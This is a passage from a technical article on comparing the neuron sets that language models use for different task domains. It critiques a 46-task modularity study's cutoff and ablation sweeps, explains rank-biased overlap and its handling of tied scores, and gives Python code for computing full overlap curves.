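| Physical reasoning | 9 | a rubber duck or an iron chain dropped in water | 12.7% | 4.7% | 2.7 |
| Language | 8 | "the actresses" or "the actress", then a verb | 9.9% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won or lost the competition | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.9 |

The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. A model counted towards a task only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Each model passed between 35 and 46 tasks, and each overlap is an average over the models that passed both tasks.

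The 46 tasks form 290 pairs within a domain and 745 across domains. Of the 290, 190 are in formal reasoning, so the headline within-domain figure of 12.9% mostly reflects arithmetic, logic and code.

To test the gap between 12.9% and 3.0%, Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. No shuffle produced a gap as large. They also grouped the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps. These clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the models have a modular architecture that mirrors the brain's, and that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

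The overlap analysis includes no brain recordings, so its link to the brain depends entirely on the tasks' domain labels. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against neural responses, and that they assigned some to a domain based on what the relevant brain network generally does.

### Four cutoffs

The supplement gives the two averages at each cutoff. The last two columns below are calculated.

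| Cutoff | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Difference | Chance J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 10.4 points | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 9.9 points | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 5.1 points | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 3.9 points | 2.6% |

The chance values assume that the percentages refer to all MLP neurons. The set sizes at 0.1% indicate this, but the supplement's table describes them as percentages of the neurons with positive scores. If the other cutoffs are also percentages of all MLP neurons, dropping negative scores doesn't change the sets as long as at least 5% of neurons score above zero.

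At all four cutoffs, tasks from the same domain overlap more on average than expected under shuffled labels. The permutation test gives p < 0.0001 in every row. The size of the difference varies much more with the cutoff than with the model. At 0.1%, the ratio for individual models ranges from 3.5 to 5.9.

The p-values don't reflect this decline because they are all at the lowest value that 10,000 shuffles can give. They are also for the average over all domains, and the sweep has no breakdown by domain. If each domain's ratio shrank in the same proportion as the average, the ratios for physical and social reasoning would both be about 0.9 at the 5% cutoff, meaning slightly less overlap inside the domain than outside it. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

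### Why the ratio falls

Han and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to dilution: the highest-scoring neurons are specific to a domain, and a looser cutoff adds weaker neurons that many tasks share. They also say some decline is mathematically expected, because sets drawn from a finite pool must become more alike as they grow.

Chance overlap explains very little of this. At the 5% cutoff, it adds about 2.6 points to each average. Subtracting it leaves averages of 11.5 and 7.6, which raises the ratio only from 1.4 to about 1.5.

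Nearly all the change comes from the overlap across domains, which more than quadruples while the overlap within domains ends up close to where it began. Some of this would happen even without dilution. Suppose that all pairs of tasks have bivariate normal scores, with a correlation of 0.77 within a domain and 0.51 across domains. These two values reproduce the published averages at 0.1%. If the correlations stay fixed as the cutoff loosens, the model predicts:

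| Cutoff | Within: observed / model | Across: observed / model | Ratio: observed / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.9% / 12.9% | 3.0% / 3.0% | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% / 20% | 4.7% / 7% | 2.1 / 2.8 |
| 5% | 14.1% / 30% | 10.2% / 14% | 1.4 / 2.1 |

The model's ratio halves as the cutoff loosens, even though the relation between the tasks is the same throughout the ranking. The difference between a strong and a moderate correlation appears larger under a strict cutoff than under a loose one. On a logarithmic scale, this halving accounts for about 60% of the observed fall from 4.3 to 1.4.

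Dilution is a good explanation for the rest. Tasks in the same domain overlap less than half as much at 5% as their overlap at 0.1% would predict, so they share a much larger fraction of their top neurons than of their moderately important ones. Tasks in different domains also overlap less than predicted, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that a few neurons rank near the top for tasks in several domains.

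The dip from 12.9% to 9.8% supports the same conclusion. Since this average falls, the overlap must fall for at least some pairs within a domain, which can't happen if the relation is bivariate normal. Drechsel and colleagues saw a similar dip for weights. However, neurons that are noisy in every task could also produce a dip.

Domain-specific sharing continues beyond the top 0.1%, despite the dilution. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, the averages imply that two tasks from the same domain share about 300 more neurons than two from different domains at the 0.1% cutoff, about 1,600 more at 1% and about 5,500 more at 5%. This excess grows more slowly than the sets, so its share of each set falls from 17% to 6%.

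*RACE* (2026) shows a similar pattern when comparing the neurons that a model uses for mathematics, code and ordinary text. The Jaccard index across all three domains is 0.26 for attention neurons at both the top 1% and the top 10%, while for MLP neurons it rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Attention neurons are still more widely shared at the top 10%, but the ratio of attention to MLP overlap falls from 3.1 to 1.9, again because the lower overlap rises while the higher one hardly changes.

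### The ablation sweep

Han and colleagues also repeated their ablation experiment at the four cutoffs, in Qwen2.5-32B only, because overlap can't show whether the shared neurons matter to the model's answers. They selected the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task's original prompt, and gave those neurons the values they take on the altered version of that prompt. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer. They never tested a task on its own neurons, because those would obviously matter.

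| Cutoff | Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 | 13.8 points |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 | 16.3 points |
| 1% | 17,695 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 | 22.8 points |
| 5% | 88,474 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 | 26.4 points |

The neuron counts and differences are calculated. The fourth column gives the damage that one domain's neurons do to the other domains. The damage in the opposite direction differs by at most half a point at every cutoff.

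Over this range the ratio falls but the difference nearly doubles, so the conclusion depends on which measure the reader uses. Han and colleagues read the falling ratio as a sign that the neurons with the strongest domain-specific effects are at the top of the ranking. In the overlap sweep, both measures fall and support the same conclusion. The ratio also has a ceiling at loose cutoffs. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so once the loss in other domains reaches 16.6 points, the ratio can't be higher than 6.0, however specific the neurons are.

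The specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured is also a difference, and it shrank as their sets grew. The two results don't conflict, because Li and Subramani's sets differed greatly in size from task to task.

The sweep also weights the domains differently from the main ablation results. At 0.1%, Qwen2.5-32B loses 24.0 points within domains in the supplement's table of models, but 18.3 in the sweep. The lower figure matches an average that counts each domain once: 32.9 points for formal reasoning, 19.6 for language, 14.9 for physical reasoning and 5.6 for social reasoning. Averaging over pairs of tasks gives a higher figure because it gives formal reasoning more weight.

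The replacement method matters even more. When Han and colleagues set the same neurons to zero instead, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 6.2 points. Zeroing each domain's neurons still caused a larger loss inside that domain than outside it.

The loss of 16.6 points in other domains at the 5% cutoff could mean that the domains share many neurons, or that corrupting 88,474 neurons harms almost any task. Corrupting the same number of random neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but the supplement's ablation sweep has no such control.

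Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did run one. Two of the paper's authors, de Varda and Fedorenko, also worked on the 46-task study. For 67 grammatical phenomena in seven smaller models, they set the most responsive units to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing random units:

| Cutoff | Selected units | Random units |
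|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

At 5%, random damage accounts for most of the loss. These units are entries of the vector passed between layers, which is an input to every later layer, so zeroing them may do more general harm than replacing MLP neurons. The figures therefore can't be applied directly to Qwen2.5-32B, but they make the loss in other domains at 5% poor evidence that domains share neurons. The extra loss within a domain is better evidence of specialization, because Han and colleagues measure it against the loss from equally large sets chosen for other domains' tasks.

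### A specialized core or broad sharing

The sweeps are consistent with two descriptions of the model. In one, each domain has a core of specialized neurons, and looser cutoffs add neurons that contribute a little to many tasks. In the other, tasks from all domains use much the same large set of neurons but rely most on different ones, so a strict cutoff makes the tasks look more separate than they are.

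The evidence for a core comes mainly from the strict cutoffs. Disabling 885 neurons, 0.05% of the total, lowers accuracy by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points on tasks in other domains. The dip in overlap within domains also suggests that tasks agree most on their highest-ranked neurons, although noise could contribute to the dip.

The evidence for broad sharing comes from the loose cutoffs. At 5%, the averages imply that two tasks share about 25% of their neurons if they come from the same domain and 19% if they don't, compared with 5% by chance. Most of the overlap within a domain is therefore no longer specific to that domain. Moderately important neurons also affect the answers. Within domains, the top 0.1% cause 18.3 points of loss, while the top 5% cause 43.0.

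Specialization is strongest among the highest-ranked neurons and weakens steadily as the cutoff loosens, but it is still present at 5%. This pattern fits a gradient better than a sharply bounded core of specialized neurons. Han and colleagues' description of the domains as relying on "largely distinct sets of neurons" is accurate at 0.1%, where tasks from different domains share about 6% of their neurons, but it would be hard to defend at 5%.

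One informal demonstration shows that removing different domains' neurons can still impair different abilities at that cutoff. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the top 5% of language neurons left the physics correct but introduced grammatical errors, while zeroing the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons left the grammar correct but introduced physics errors. The demonstration used a single question, and each neuron set came from scores averaged over all of a domain's tasks.

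Two tasks can also share neurons without sharing a computation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate subspaces, which are directions in the combined activity of many neurons. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks that require unrelated computations, they tested whether disabling one part of a network harmed only the first task and disabling another harmed only the second. In one type of network, the score for this pattern was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons and 0.47 when they were subspaces. In language models, they likewise separated syntax from semantics, even though the two used overlapping neurons. Two domains could therefore share many of their top 5% of neurons and still use them independently.

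Low overlap is also ambiguous, because tasks with few units in common may still have circuits that can perform each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks. But when they tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, the grammatical tasks looked similar to one another and clearly different from tasks that use language for other purposes.

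### What the permutation test leaves open

The permutation test shows that the domain labels are related to the overlaps, but not why. Tasks in the same domain often share more than the kind of reasoning they require. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a third scenario.

To check whether similar wording could explain the result, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks using each of four measures of prompt similarity. The best measure, a model that represents whole sentences, matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neuron overlap. Domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each measure, but its standardized coefficient was only 0.14 when they controlled for the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others. Wording therefore explains some of the pattern but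 not all. None of the measures directly captures the form of the answer, such as a choice between two fixed words, which could matter because the scores come from the last token before the answer.

A second check used GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, and this ratio fell to 1.6 when Han and colleagues excluded the language tasks. They conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. The comparison has limited sensitivity because GPT-2 small has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so a 0.1% cutoff would keep about 37 per task.

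Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied the same scoring method to a 410-million-parameter model while they trained it from scratch. They compared two versions of a determiner–noun task, one with regular plurals such as "boys" and the other with irregular plurals such as "axes". Before training, when the model's weights were random, the two versions already shared 15% of their top 1% of neurons. The model had not yet learned any grammar, so this overlap must come from how the prompts interact with the architecture.

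Li and Li therefore argue that random sets are the wrong baseline. They instead use 4.2%, the average overlap of two related pairs of tasks. An overlap of 15 times chance is 3.6 times this baseline. The 4.2% figure can't correct the 46-task sweep because it comes from only three grammatical tasks in one small model. In the sweep, the overlap across domains is already a more realistic baseline than chance.

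Their later measurements support Han and colleagues' view that overlap depends on the model's ability. As the model learned the language tasks, the overlap between the two versions rose to between 53% and 61%. The physical tasks, which the model was not learning, mostly overlapped no more with one another than with tasks from other domains.

A larger gap is that none of the supplement's robustness checks compares the neuron sets from two halves of one task's prompts. The checks vary the cutoff, the ablation method and the measure of prompt similarity. Without a split-half comparison, we don't know how much two sets for the same task would overlap, so the overlap of about 23% between tasks in the same domain at the 0.1% cutoff could mean either that the tasks use different neurons or that the scores are noisy.

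Kryvosheieva and colleagues did make this check, and their top 1% sets from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. They scored each unit by how differently it responds to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, without a gradient, so attribution scores could be more or less stable than theirs. Reliability may also vary between the 46 tasks, which have from 204 to 2,664 prompt pairs. The two smallest are both social tasks, and noise in their scores could partly explain why social reasoning has the lowest within-domain overlap.

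Four cutoffs also leave most of the curve unknown. The sweep has no measurements between 0.1% and 1%, where the overlap within domains could fall well below 9.8% and recover, or above 5%, where the two averages must eventually meet. It changes only the number of neurons kept, but other choices can alter the sets just as much. When Li and Li ranked neurons by absolute instead of signed score, each task's new set had a Jaccard index of at most 0.28 with its old one.

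## Rank-biased overlap: one number from all cutoffs

Overlaps measured at different cutoffs can support different conclusions. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the overlaps at all cutoffs into one number, giving the most weight to the top of the rankings. The researcher has to choose a persistence p instead of k, and p sets how quickly the weights fall as the cutoff grows.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced rank-biased overlap in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* to compare the results that two search engines return for the same query. The top results matter most, each list leaves out documents that the other includes, and a list can stop at any length. Only the first condition applies to neurons, because both tasks rank the same finite pool.

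### A weighted average of the overlap curve

Let A_d be the overlap fraction f at depth d, that is, at a cutoff of k = d. Then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, with d running from 1 upwards and p between 0 and 1.

The weights are 1 − p at depth 1, (1 − p)p at depth 2, (1 − p)p² at depth 3, and so on. They add up to 1 because 1 + p + p² + … equals 1/(1 − p). RBO is therefore a weighted average, which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. Top-k overlap is also a weighted average, with all its weight at depth k.

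The weights come from a simple model of a person reading search results, described in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (Tan and Clarke, 2014). The reader starts at the top and, after each result, continues to the next with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. The reader therefore stops at depth d with probability (1 − p)p^(d−1), which is the weight of A_d. This makes RBO the expected overlap fraction at the depth where the reader stops. The mean stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p = 0.9, a value of p that Tan and Clarke call typical.

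### Two lists of five

Take the rankings a b c d e and b a f c g.

| Depth d | Shared items | A_d | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | a, b | 1 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 3 | a, b | 0.667 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 4 | a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 5 | a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| 6 and below | unknown | unknown | 0.590 | 0.031 |

At p = 0.9, multiplying each A_d by its weight and adding up the first five rows gives 0.238. This truncated sum is too low to serve as a similarity score, because 59% of the weight belongs to depths beyond the end of the lists. Two identical lists of five would score only 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. *GUDA* (2026), a study of which training images influence an image generator, uses the truncated form on lists of 16 and notes that the maximum score is then about 0.815.

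Webber and his co-authors account for the missing part with a lower bound, an upper bound and an estimate between them. For the lower bound, they assume that the lists share nothing more, so the overlap here falls to 3/6 at depth 6, 3/7 at depth 7 and so on. For the upper bound, they assume that the missing matches appear as early as possible, which here gives an overlap of 5/6 at depth 6 and complete overlap from depth 7. For the estimate, called extrapolated RBO, they assume that the last observed overlap fraction holds at every greater depth. This adds p⁵ × 0.6 = 0.354 to the truncated sum, for a total of 0.592.

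| | Truncated sum | Lower bound | Extrapolated | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.238 | 0.396 | 0.592 | 0.819 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.413 | 0.418 | 0.428 |

The bounds at p = 0.5 are close together because only 3% of the weight is unobserved. The extrapolated value is lower than at p = 0.9, since half the weight falls on depth 1, where the two lists differ only because a and b have swapped places.

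A researcher who has scored every neuron has complete rankings and needs no extrapolation. Extrapolation matters when a paper publishes only its top neurons, but the result can then be badly wrong. In the earlier crossing example, pair 1 shared 50 of its top 100 neurons and had otherwise independent rankings. At p = 0.999, extrapolating from the top 100 gives an RBO of 0.48, while the full rankings give 0.12. The extrapolated value is too high because the method assumes that half of all later neurons are shared too.

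### What persistence means for neurons

With p = 0.9, RBO depends mostly on the top ten or so neurons in each list. The overlaps at depths 1 to 10 carry 65% of the weight, but the top ten neurons account for about 86%, because they also count towards the overlap at every greater depth. In a model with a million neurons, all the others share the remaining 14%.

A single neuron can then dominate the result. If one neuron ranks first for both tasks and the tasks share no others, A_d is 1/d at every depth, and RBO is

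(1 − p)/p × ln(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 this is 0.26, which looks like substantial sharing. At p = 0.999 it is 0.007.

A mean depth of 1,000 neurons requires p = 0.999, and 10,000 requires p = 0.9999. These values of p look almost the same, so the mean depth is easier to interpret. The same p also corresponds to a different fraction of each model's neurons. A mean depth of 1,000 is 0.08% of the neurons in Mistral-Small-24B but 0.42% of those in Gemma 2 2B. To keep the mean depth at a fixed fraction q of a model's N neurons, one can set p = 1 − 1/(qN). For q = 0.1%, that gives 0.9992 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.9958 for Gemma 2 2B.

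Since the chance overlap at depth d is d/N, the expected RBO of two random rankings is the mean depth divided by N:

random RBO ≈ 1/((1 − p)N)

This is the chance overlap at a cutoff equal to the mean depth. With 100,000 neurons, it is 0.0001 at p = 0.9, 0.01 at p = 0.999 and 0.1 at p = 0.9999. For complete rankings, the exact value is this multiplied by 1 − p^N, which matters only when the mean depth is a large fraction of the pool. The noise floor and ceiling for rank-biased overlap are likewise weighted averages of their own curves.

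RBO includes every cutoff but puts most of its weight on a fairly narrow range. At p = 0.999, 80% of the weight lies between depths of about 105 and 2,300. With the same p, cutoffs looser than 1% get about two millionths of the weight in Mistral-Small-24B. No single p could have covered the full range of cutoffs Han and colleagues tested, because their loosest was 100 times their strictest.

Choosing p is therefore much like choosing k. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) adjusted p by hand until an RBO-based score ranked search systems in nearly the same order as a standard score for the top k results. The best matches were p = 0.80 for k = 3, 0.85 for k = 5, 0.90 for k = 10 and 0.95 for k = 20.

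Search researchers can argue for a value of p based on how far people read down a list of results. That reasoning doesn't apply to neurons, so it can't justify the customary p = 0.9 here. The choice of p needs another basis, such as the number of neurons a task needs. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which would suggest a mean depth of 200, or p = 0.995, for that task in that model.

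### Which of two pairs scores higher

When two overlap curves cross, the choice of p can decide which pair of tasks has the higher RBO. In the crossing example, pair 1 has a small shared core, while pair 2 has bivariate normal scores with a correlation of 0.5. The RBO calculation assumes that pair 1's 50 shared neurons are in random order within each task's top 100.

| p | Mean depth | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Random rankings |
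|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

Pair 1 scores five times as high as pair 2 at p = 0.99 and less than half as high at p = 0.9999. The two scores tie at a mean depth of about 1,100, although the overlap curves cross just above k = 500. The tie comes later because the score still includes the strict cutoffs, where pair 1 has far more overlap.

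At p = 0.999, both pairs score 0.12, so the scores alone don't show that the pairs differ. Pair 1 also scores 0.12 at p = 0.9999, but random rankings would score 0.10 there, so the score barely reflects its shared core. At p = 0.9, the core is hard to see because the score depends mostly on the top few ranks. With the core's 50 neurons scattered through the top 100, the two top tens share only half a neuron on average.

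### Attention heads from one example to ten

RBO suits attention heads better than neurons, since a model has hundreds of heads but hundreds of thousands of neurons. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses it to test whether a model relies on the same heads when its prompt contains one example of a rule as when it contains ten. The model sees three-word patterns of arbitrary words, in which the third word repeats either the first or the second, and has to complete a new pattern.

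Earlier work found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn the words into variables, induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads turn the result back into a word. Wessel scored every head for each stage by activation patching, averaged the scores over 200 prompt pairs and both rules, and compared the complete rankings at p = 0.9. The table gives the RBO between the rankings for one example and ten. The last column gives the value for random rankings, calculated from the formula above.

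| Model | Abstraction | Induction | Retrieval | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.009 |

Wessel compares these results with baselines of 0.12 and 0.1, which are both too high. The 0.12 is the number of heads that two random top-five sets from Gemma's 208 heads would share on average, and the 0.1 is 1 − p. Correcting the baselines strengthens the finding that the rankings are related. A permutation test also supports this finding, with a p-value below 0.001 for every comparison.

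The stability of the rankings is less clear. For Qwen3 4B's induction heads, the same head ranks first with one example and with ten, but it is the only head the two top fives share. The overlap fraction therefore falls from 100% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 5. It must average about 42% at greater depths for the rank-biased overlap to reach 0.45. Wessel interprets this as the leading heads changing places rather than new ones joining, which is consistent with the higher overlap at greater depths. Many other overlap curves would also give a score of 0.45.

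The lowest scores come from the one-example prompts, where the measured effects are weakest, so noise may account for part of the difference. Resampling the prompt pairs gave narrow intervals, such as 0.40 to 0.51 for the score of 0.45, but finding the noise ceiling would require computing the RBO between two halves of the one-example data.

The stronger evidence for a common mechanism is that, in Gemma 2 2B, copying the heads' activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy on one of the rules from 17% to 88%.

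*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) ranks segments of a model's input, rather than neurons, by their influence on its answer, then uses rank-biased overlap to compare the rankings before and after fine-tuning. Changing p from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the scores, but the comparison between attribution methods stayed largely the same. This is a mild test, because the mean depth rises only from 2 to 5, while for neurons mean depths of 10 and 10,000 are both defensible.

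### Plain average overlap

Average overlap is a simpler alternative that gives every depth up to a limit n the same weight:

average overlap = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n)/n

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) lists average overlap alongside the top-k Jaccard index for comparing rankings of feature importance. For the two lists of five, average overlap is (0 + 1 + 0.667 + 0.75 + 0.6)/5 = 0.603. It still favours the top ranks, because an item that both lists rank first counts at every depth, while one that enters the overlap at the final depth counts only once.

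Averaging the overlap over all cutoffs up to a limit n replaces the choice of k with a choice of n, and the average can order pairs differently from the overlap at a single cutoff. For the two crossing pairs, the average overlap up to n = 1,000 is 14% for pair 1 and 9% for pair 2, the reverse of their order at k = 1,000. Averaging over the whole pool of N neurons doesn't remove the need to choose n, because most of the average would then come from loose cutoffs, where any two tasks overlap. Even random rankings have an average overlap of about n/(2N), which reaches 0.5 when n = N.

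*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) prefers RBO because extending the lists can't lower it, whereas it can lower average overlap. In the lists of five, average overlap drops from 0.604 at depth 4 to 0.603 at depth 5, while the truncated RBO at p = 0.9 rises from 0.199 to 0.238. The truncated sum and the lower bound have this advantage, but the extrapolated value, which most papers report, falls from 0.69 to 0.59 over the same step.

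### Neurons with equal scores

All of these measures need a strict order, and neuron scores don't always provide one. A neuron that is silent on both prompts of every pair has an attribution score of exactly zero, so all such neurons tie. Ranking neurons by how many of 1,000 prompts they are selected on, as a consensus rule might, produces even more ties, because hundreds of thousands of neurons share only 1,001 possible values.

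Many sorting programs leave tied neurons in the order in which they are stored. That order is the same for both tasks, so the same tied neurons enter both sets. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured this effect on attention heads. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a proof and compared the top ten heads, out of 1,024, in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They ranked the heads by number of connections, so many heads tied. With ties in storage order, the average Jaccard index was 0.67 on proofs that both models got right and 0.55 on near misses. When they broke ties at random, both values fell to about 0.03. A separate scoring method that left no ties at the cutoff gave 0.006, which is about the value expected by chance.

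Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, develop three versions of RBO that handle ties explicitly. They differ in how they calculate the overlap at a depth that cuts through a tied group:

- The w-variant, which follows the 2010 paper, puts every tied item at the top rank of its group. The whole group enters the set at once, and the overlap is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two set sizes.
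- The a-variant averages the overlap over every possible order of the tied items. If ten items tie for four remaining places, each counts as 0.4 of a member.
- The b-variant counts shared items in the same way as the a-variant but divides by a smaller number, to allow for the information that the ties removed. A ranking compared with itself then always scores 1.

Suppose two tasks each have 300 neurons with non-zero scores, out of 100,000, and share 150 of them. A cutoff of k = 1,000 then leaves 700 places in each set for neurons that score zero.

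| Treatment of ties | Overlap fraction at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Storage order | 0.85 |
| w-variant | 1.00 |
| a-variant | 0.16 |
| b-variant | 0.51 |

In the a-variant, each zero-scoring neuron counts as 700/99,700, or 0.007, of a member. The 150 shared neurons count in full and the other neurons add about 7, so the overlap is about 157 out of 1,000. The b-variant divides the same 157 by about 305, so its result is close to the 50% overlap among neurons with non-zero scores.

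Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items really are equal, and one of the other two when their true order is unknown. The w-variant works poorly for neurons that score zero, even though these seem to be really equal. With it, both sets contain the entire pool from depth 301 onwards, so the overlap is 1. At p = 0.999, 74% of the weight lies beyond depth 300, so these two tasks would score at least 0.74 even if they had no non-zero neurons in common. The b-variant's overlap also rises as zeros fill the sets, reaching 0.90 at k = 10,000. The a-variant gives 0.11 there, close to the chance value of 0.10, which makes it the easiest of the three to compare with random rankings.

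Corsi and Urbano compared 9,256 pairs of search rankings that contained ties. At p = 0.9, the gap between ordinary RBO with randomly broken ties and the tie-aware versions averaged 0.02 for the w- and b-variants and less than 0.01 for the a-variant. A few gaps were much larger, up to the full range of 1 for w and b and up to 0.26 for a. About 12% of comparisons differed by more than 0.01. In 100,000 pairs of synthetic rankings, where 54% of items were tied on average, that share rose to about 70%, and the b-variant differed from ordinary RBO by more than 0.1 in a fifth of cases.

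The gaps were largest when the ties were near the top. When neurons are ranked by absolute score, the zeros are all tied at the bottom, so their effect on rank-biased overlap depends on p. With 300 non-zero neurons, a researcher can ignore the zeros at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.999 most of the rank-biased overlap depends on how the software sorts them.

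## Reporting the whole overlap curve

Two very different pairs of tasks can have the same rank-biased overlap, or the same overlap at a single cutoff. Publishing the whole overlap curve avoids this problem and takes little more work than computing one value.

### One sort for every cutoff

The whole overlap curve can be computed from each neuron's worse rank across the two tasks. If a neuron ranks 40th for one task and 900th for the other, its worse rank is 900, and it belongs to both top-k sets only when k is at least 900. The number of shared neurons at k is therefore the number of neurons whose worse rank is at most k, so sorting the neurons once by worse rank gives the full curve. This is much faster than building and intersecting both top-k sets at every k, which takes a million intersections for a million neurons.

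Boulesteix and Slawski also define the intersection as the number of genes that rank within the top k of both lists. In *Reproducibility of mass spectrometry based metabolomics data*, Ghosh, Philtron and colleagues (2021) use the worse of a molecule's two ranks, which they call the maximum rank, to separate molecules that rank consistently across two replicate experiments from those that don't.

In the ten-neuron example, neurons 1 to 10 have worse ranks of 3, 5, 3, 4, 8, 10, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Counting them gives the whole curve:

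| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with worse rank k | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared neurons (running total) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |

The full curve has a local peak of 0.80 at k = 5, which the original four cutoffs missed.

The calculation takes a few lines of Python. The random numbers break ties separately for each task, which avoids the false overlap that comes from breaking ties by storage order.

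```python
import numpy as np

def ranks(score, rng):
    order = np.lexsort((rng.random(len(score)), -score))
    r = np.empty(len(score), dtype=int)
    r[order] = np.arange(1, len(score) + 1)
    return r

def overlap_curve(score_a, score_b, rng):
    worse = np.maximum(ranks(score_a, rng), ranks(score_b, rng))
    n = len(worse)
    shared = np.cumsum(np.bincount(worse, minlength=n + 1)[1:])
    return shared / np.arange(1, n + 1)
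```

A similar shortcut works for score thresholds. A neuron passes the threshold for both tasks when the lower of its two scores does, so the lower score replaces the worse rank. The two sets can differ in size under a threshold, so the plot should show both sizes at each threshold.

### Drawing the plot

The k axis should be logarithmic. In Mistral-Small-24B, a linear axis would squeeze every cutoff stricter than 1% into the first hundredth of the plot. A logarithmic axis starting at k = 100 gives them about half the width. A second scale can show k as a percentage of the pool, which helps readers compare models of different sizes.

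The plot needs four lines:

- the observed overlap
- the chance overlap, q
- the noise floor, estimated by flipping signs
- the noise ceiling, estimated from split halves and adjusted to the full number of prompts

Each task has its own ceiling, and the geometric mean of the two is a reasonable ceiling for the pair. If the scores are normal and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the separate ceilings at the top 1% are 13% and 54%. Two such tasks with identical true scores would overlap by 24%, which is close to the geometric mean of 26% but well below the ordinary average of 33%.

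Gene researchers have drawn such plots for more than twenty years. *Multiple Lab Comparison of Microarray Platforms* (Irizarry, Warren and colleagues, 2004) introduced the "correspondence at the top" plot, which shows the proportion of genes that two lists share against the length of the lists. Ten laboratories measured the same RNA samples with three kinds of microarray, a device that records the activity of thousands of genes at once. Each laboratory made its measurements twice, ranked the genes each time by how much their activity differed between two samples, and compared the two rankings.

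The choice of list length changed which laboratory looked best. One laboratory's two lists shared 44% of their top 25 genes, which ranked eighth of ten. They shared 81% of their top 100, which ranked first. Another laboratory's overlap fell from 72% for the top 25 to 50% for the top 100.

Irizarry and colleagues also added two of the reference lines above. A shaded band marked the overlap needed to reject chance at the 0.001 level, and each laboratory's agreement with itself served as a ceiling. One laboratory shared 52% to 60% of its top 100 genes with four others that used the same kind of microarray, which is close to the 65% shared by its own two lists.

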